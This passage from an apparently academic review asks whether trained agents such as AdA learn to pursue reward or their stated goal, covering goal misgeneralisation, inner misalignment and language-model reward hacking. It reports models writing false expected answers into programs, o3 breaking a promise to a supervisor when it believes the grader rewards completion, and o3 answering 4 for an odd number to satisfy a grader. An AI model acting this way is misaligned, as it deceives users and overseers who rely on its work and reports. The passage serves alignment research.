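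Turner argues that selecting agents for getting a lot of reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, so training need not produce agents that want reward. For example, if the goal is always the only red object in a room, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. XLand is an extreme case, since the stated goal accompanies reward on every step of every task.

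Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably picks reward when it can't both get reward and complete the task. AdA would face that choice in the conflict test. The definition doesn't require an internal representation of reward, so the test could answer Turner's question even if nobody can interpret AdA's activations.

Part of Turner's original reasoning fits AdA less well, because it assumed that an agent early in training has no concept of reward for training to strengthen. Turner has since accepted that this assumption fails for language models, which have read about reward before their reinforcement learning begins. It also fails for AdA, for the simpler reason that AdA receives the reward as an input from the first step. Training could equally have strengthened a tendency to increase that reward or a tendency to make the stated goal true.

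The writer Gwern gives the main reply in *when is reward ever the optimization target*, which compares two networks that choose between two levers. One has no inputs and learns to pull the left lever. When the levers swap, it keeps pulling left. The other is a recurrent network that receives its history of rewards. Even with its weights frozen, it pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times after a swap and then switches. On this view, the outer algorithm may only strengthen past behavior, but it can produce an inner algorithm that maximizes reward.

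The example works only if the levers also swap during training. Otherwise training would not prepare the recurrent network for a swap, and its choices could be independent of its rewards, as the heart-collecting network's were. Gwern also notes that a one-line rule could replace the trained network and use far less computation. The rule keeps the same lever while recent rewards add up to enough and switches when they don't. It responds to reward without representing it as an aim, so even a clear switch to the black sphere in the conflict test would not show that AdA is an optimiser in Hubinger's sense.

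Gwern also remarks that if the recurrent network had an extra input showing which lever currently gives reward, it would learn to use that input and switch levers without a single failure. AdA's encoded goal is much like that extra input. Gwern's example shows that a network can learn to follow reward when it has no better signal, but AdA has always had a better signal in its encoded goal.

### Leike's definition of inner misalignment

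In *What is inner alignment?*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike uses meta-reinforcement learning to explain what it would mean for a learned algorithm to have the wrong goal. Leike changes the usual setup by hiding the rewards from the agent, which receives only observations as it acts in a series of new tasks. The training algorithm still uses the rewards to adjust the agent's weights. To do well, the agent has to learn which observations go with reward.

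In the simplest version, pulling a lever returns a list of numbers *o* instead of a coin. The hidden reward is

$$r=f(o),$$

where *f* is the same function for every machine. The network can only choose well if it has learned an approximation of *f*. If a new set of machines produces numbers unlike those in training, the approximation may be wrong, and the network will then skilfully choose levers that score well on the wrong function. Leike calls a policy inner misaligned if the reward function it implicitly represents doesn't match the desired one on the tasks it meets after training.

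Leike's real example is a 2021 experiment by Koch, Langosco and others. They trained an agent to reach a yellow gem in a maze. When they then offered it a yellow star and a red gem, it consistently chose the star. Its training had given it no way to tell whether colour or shape mattered, just as AdA's training gives it no way to tell whether the stated goal or the reward matters.

Unlike Leike's agent, AdA observes reward and could in principle use it to correct a mistaken idea of its task. The anti-expert experiment shows that observing reward is not enough if the agent has never had to use it this way. An experimenter could match Leike's setup by fixing AdA's reward input at zero during testing. If the scores hardly changed, AdA would be relying on the encoded goal and what it sees.

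Leike thinks designers can fix this kind of failure by retraining the agent on the new tasks, provided they have a reward function they trust on those tasks and notice the change in time. An agent can also cause the change itself. In one of Leike's examples, a game-playing system drives away some users with toxic language, and those who remain choose games whose rules the system misunderstands.

### Goal misgeneralisation, 2021–2022

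Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation by behavior alone, which suits AdA better because nobody has found a represented goal inside it. Under their definition, it occurs when a system is capable of the intended task in a new setting but acts as though it had a different goal that fitted the training equally well. They count a system as capable if a little tuning would make it do the task. This rules out AdA's failure on Spacer Tool, which persisted even after fine-tuning.

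In the best-known case, another experiment by Langosco and others, an agent learned to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a level. When they moved the coin, the agent ran to the right anyway. Shah and colleagues found that more varied training prevents this.

In another case, only the length of the episodes changed between training and testing. The agent earned reward for collecting apples and lost reward when monsters caught it, and it could pick up shields for protection. It trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, so it collected fewer apples, even though shields had never earned it any reward. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not have this problem.

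A language model showed the same failure without any reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion weights, ten worked examples in which the model asks for the values of two unknowns and then calculates a sum. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher still asked, "What's 6?" It had learned this unwanted habit from its context, while its weights stayed fixed.

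Most of these cases were built to show that the failure is possible, so they are weak evidence of how common it is. In all of them, though, as in AdA's case, the designers' reward was correct and the training was consistent with more than one goal.

### Language models and misleading feedback

Newer studies of language models look at a related problem, in which the score or feedback itself is faulty. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that a system can come to exploit such faults through changes to its weights, selection among its outputs, or revisions to a lasting prompt, so freezing the weights does not prevent the problem.

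*COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on programming. A model writes a program, sees one test that the program fails, and revises it, up to eight times. On 184 problems, the researchers swapped the expected answers of two tests, so a correct program would fail both. The feedback then contradicted the problem statement, much as the reward would contradict the goal in the conflict test.

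All six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (both from 2025), did worse after revising than on their first attempt. Claude's results kept falling with each revision when the tests were false, but kept rising when they were correct. GPT-5 tended to break its program after a false test and fix it after a correct one.

Chen and colleagues also counted the harmful revisions made by two small models before and after reinforcement learning:

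| Model | Before training | After training | After training that included false tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 229 | 855 | 85 |
| R1-Distill 8B | 61 | 196 | 119 |

Models that program better have more correct programs to spoil, but this alone can't explain such a large increase in the middle column, since Qwen3's success rate on ordinary problems rose only from 47% to 57%.

In most models, the most common of these errors was to reinterpret the problem and solve the new version. This can be an honest mistake rather than an attempt to game the score, because tests are usually good evidence of what a user wants. Writing the false answer directly into the program is harder to excuse. This made up about a third of Qwen3's errors before training (73 of 229) and about half afterwards (435 of 855).

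The last column of the table is the most relevant to AdA. In that training, the feedback was sometimes false but the reward still depended on correct hidden tests, so the models learned not to rely on feedback blindly. They also relied less on feedback in general, and the Qwen3 version did slightly worse on a separate set of problems. Models seem to learn to rely on whichever inputs are reliable in training. If the reward input were false in some of AdA's training tasks, but its weights were still updated according to the stated goal, AdA should learn to follow the goal. If the goal input were false instead, it should learn to follow the reward.

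*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) finds a similar preference for visible scores in language models with no task-specific training. In small grid worlds originally built for reinforcement learning agents, leading models earned high observed reward but did poorly on a hidden safety objective. This is less like AdA's case, because the models were not given that objective.

### Beliefs about the grader

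The language-model experiment closest in purpose to the conflict test is in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the automatic grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

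Both copies then faced a task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. Learning that the grader rewards honesty changed its behavior. The documents did not teach it to break promises, since 87% is close to its rate before it had read any. In separate tests of coding style, the models also sided with the grader more as training progressed, while their preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little.

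This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a language model more responsive to what it believes earns reward. But the models learned these beliefs through changes to their weights, so this isn't evidence of drift within a context. The same paper does report cases in which o3 responded to signs of a grader in its context. One version added an unrelated pattern to its code because a grading file in its workspace checked for it. On tests for reward-seeking, two versions took final actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42% of transcripts. The group's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes a user asking a late version of o3 for a random odd number when a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4.

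Højmark and colleagues avoided relying on prompts like these for their main measurement because a capable model may recognise the conflict as a test and choose whatever it thinks the testers want. AdA has read nothing about graders or tests, so an experimenter could change its reward input without raising that suspicion. For the same reason, the o3 results transfer poorly to AdA. A language model can have beliefs about who is scoring it and why, while AdA receives only a numerical reward. That reward was also correct at every step of AdA's training, whereas a language model's graders may sometimes have rewarded the wrong thing.
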